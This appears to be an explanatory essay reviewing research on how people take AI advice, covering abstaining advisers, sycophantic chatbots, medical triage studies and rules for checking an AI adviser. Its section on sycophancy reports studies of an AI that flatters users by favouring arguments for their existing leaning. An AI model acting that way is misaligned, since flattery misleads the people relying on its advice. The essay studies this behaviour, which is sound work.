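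The AI's errors were part of the design, so the loss of accuracy is weak evidence about everyday use. Newer models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, and people using a reliable AI have good reason to say "I don't know" less often. But it is worrying that people held back so little from answering when the AI was unreliable, including when its answers appeared without their asking.

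### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

The AI could instead withhold some of its advice. Suppose it is right in 75 cases out of 100, and it withholds advice in 20 cases, 15 of which it would have got wrong. It is then right in 70 of the remaining 80, or about 88%. Users who follow everything it recommends would make fewer mistakes without having to spot its errors, provided they don't react badly when it gives no advice.

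Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested that reaction with 455 people who each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement saving. The AI gave one group a recommendation on every question but gave the other none on two of the middle questions. People in the second group knew it would advise only when it judged its input useful. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions.

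Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% switched when the AI always advised and 53.3% when it sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The silences seem to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of the advice. When their first answers were wrong, the self-rated experts who got advice every time became less willing to switch as the experiment went on, while those who got it only some of the time did not.

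Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because the self-rated experts found the tasks less demanding when the AI was sometimes silent. But they estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

The experiment also can't show whether withholding advice helps people avoid errors, because the AI's recommendations were always sound and the researchers chose at random which questions it gave no advice on. Some of the switching between answers was also pointless, since each question had two good answers and the AI often recommended the one the participant hadn't chosen. An exploratory analysis suggests that withholding advice improved the experts' final answers relative to everyone else's, but a test with an AI that makes mistakes would be more informative.

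### Sycophantic advice

A sycophantic AI tells users what they seem to want to hear. Many researchers fear that it will push people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to an AI model for about three minutes before deciding.

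The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the AI than if they decided alone. In tasks with a right answer, talking to the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected the AI to drive people further apart.

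Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still picking up useful facts. Other results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. When the researchers made the AI even more sycophantic, its advice brought people together less, perhaps because the flattery exceeded what they were used to, but it still didn't leave them further apart than no advice did.

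This is reassuring about short conversations on unfamiliar problems, but it is weaker evidence about a client who returns to the same chatbot for months hoping to hear that 5% is enough. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, including in tasks with no right answer, where nobody can check whether the extra confidence was justified.

### When the AI knows and the patient doesn't find out

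In all these experiments, the AI received a complete question, whereas real users have to describe their problem first. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and others used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine.

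| | Models given the full description | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with an AI model did no better than people without one. Participants often left out important symptoms, so the models had less information than when they received the full text. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but usually alongside wrong suggestions. Many participants then left the relevant condition out of their answer.

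Only the second of these losses is a failure to use good advice. A more persuasive model would not have prevented the first, and it might have made the second worse by making its wrong suggestions equally convincing. Testing the models alone would not have revealed either loss.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones do better in tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six newer models chose the right level of care in 78.7% of cases when they could answer freely, and in 84.4% when they had to pick a letter. The cases differed from those in the earlier study, so the rise from 56.3% isn't a clean comparison. The newer models were also less accurate when a case contained only symptoms and no objective findings, which is often the situation for someone at home. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy fell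 from 82.5% to 65.8%.

Test results also depend on how researchers count. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The paper's best-known finding is that the feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format* objects that this figure pools 16 variants of each case. It reports that in the basic versions the feature underrated the urgency of one of the four emergencies, though four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

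A newer version isn't always better either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compared older and newer versions from four companies. Overall accuracy rose by 25.0 points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, but fell by 5.4 for Claude Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-5. Gemini Pro also became slightly worse at recognising emergencies, though its overall accuracy rose.

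None of these newer tests involved people using the models, so they can't show whether patients now benefit more from them. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice comes mainly from what they say they intend to do.

*SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial aimed at the first breakdown. Each of its 13,917 participants talked to one of five versions of an AI system, some of which asked follow-up questions instead of leaving the user to decide what to mention. The trial measures how accurate the AI's list of possible diagnoses is. If the questions improve that list, patients will get better advice but will still have to pick out the right part of it.

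### Rules for someone using an AI adviser

Checking the adviser's record on similar questions has the best experimental support. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned from feedback to distrust an AI that kept misleading them. A user can get some feedback by asking questions with known answers. An adviser that is right 80% of the time will answer at least seven out of ten questions correctly in 88% of such tests, compared with 17% for one that is right half the time. The pension client could take ten questions from official guidance, including a few about people with debts. The psychiatric results suggest repeating the test when the company releases a new version. A good score is a reason to trust the AI on questions of that kind, but weak evidence of its accuracy on others.

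The evidence for forming a view before reading advice is mixed. In all of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in their first answers were harder to persuade, but confident people may differ in other ways, and they resisted good advice too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own answer first. Together, these reduced over-reliance, though people had to work harder. However, the students who estimated calories without knowing the food did better because they had no opinion to defend. A reasonable compromise is to form a view first when you know something about the subject or doubt the adviser, and to read the advice first when the adviser has a strong record and you would only be guessing.

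The case for asking the AI what would change its answer is mainly theoretical. If the pension chatbot replies that it would recommend less than 8% to someone with expensive debts, the client learns that their credit card matters and can mention it. This should help with omissions like those that hurt Bean and colleagues' participants, but it is less likely to expose a mistake in the AI's reasoning. In the nearest test, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), some participants checked factual claims using AI arguments for both sides. They were less confident than people who had read retrieved source material, but this held for their correct judgments as much as for their wrong ones.

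Matching answers from the same model are weak confirmation, even if it was asked to look at the problem from another angle the second time. The used-car experiment showed how easily people mistake such agreement for independent support. Agreement from a source that doesn't share the model's errors is stronger confirmation, for the same reason that a forecaster should prefer the less correlated of two equally accurate opinions.

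The evidence partly supports ignoring how polished an AI's answer is. Steyvers and colleagues showed that longer answers make people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong, so a user loses little by ignoring length. But none of these experiments tested whether people can ignore it when they try. Asking for a short answer may be easier than resisting a long one. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" are worth heeding only if the AI has tended to be wrong more often when it expressed doubt, which the ten test questions can also help to show.
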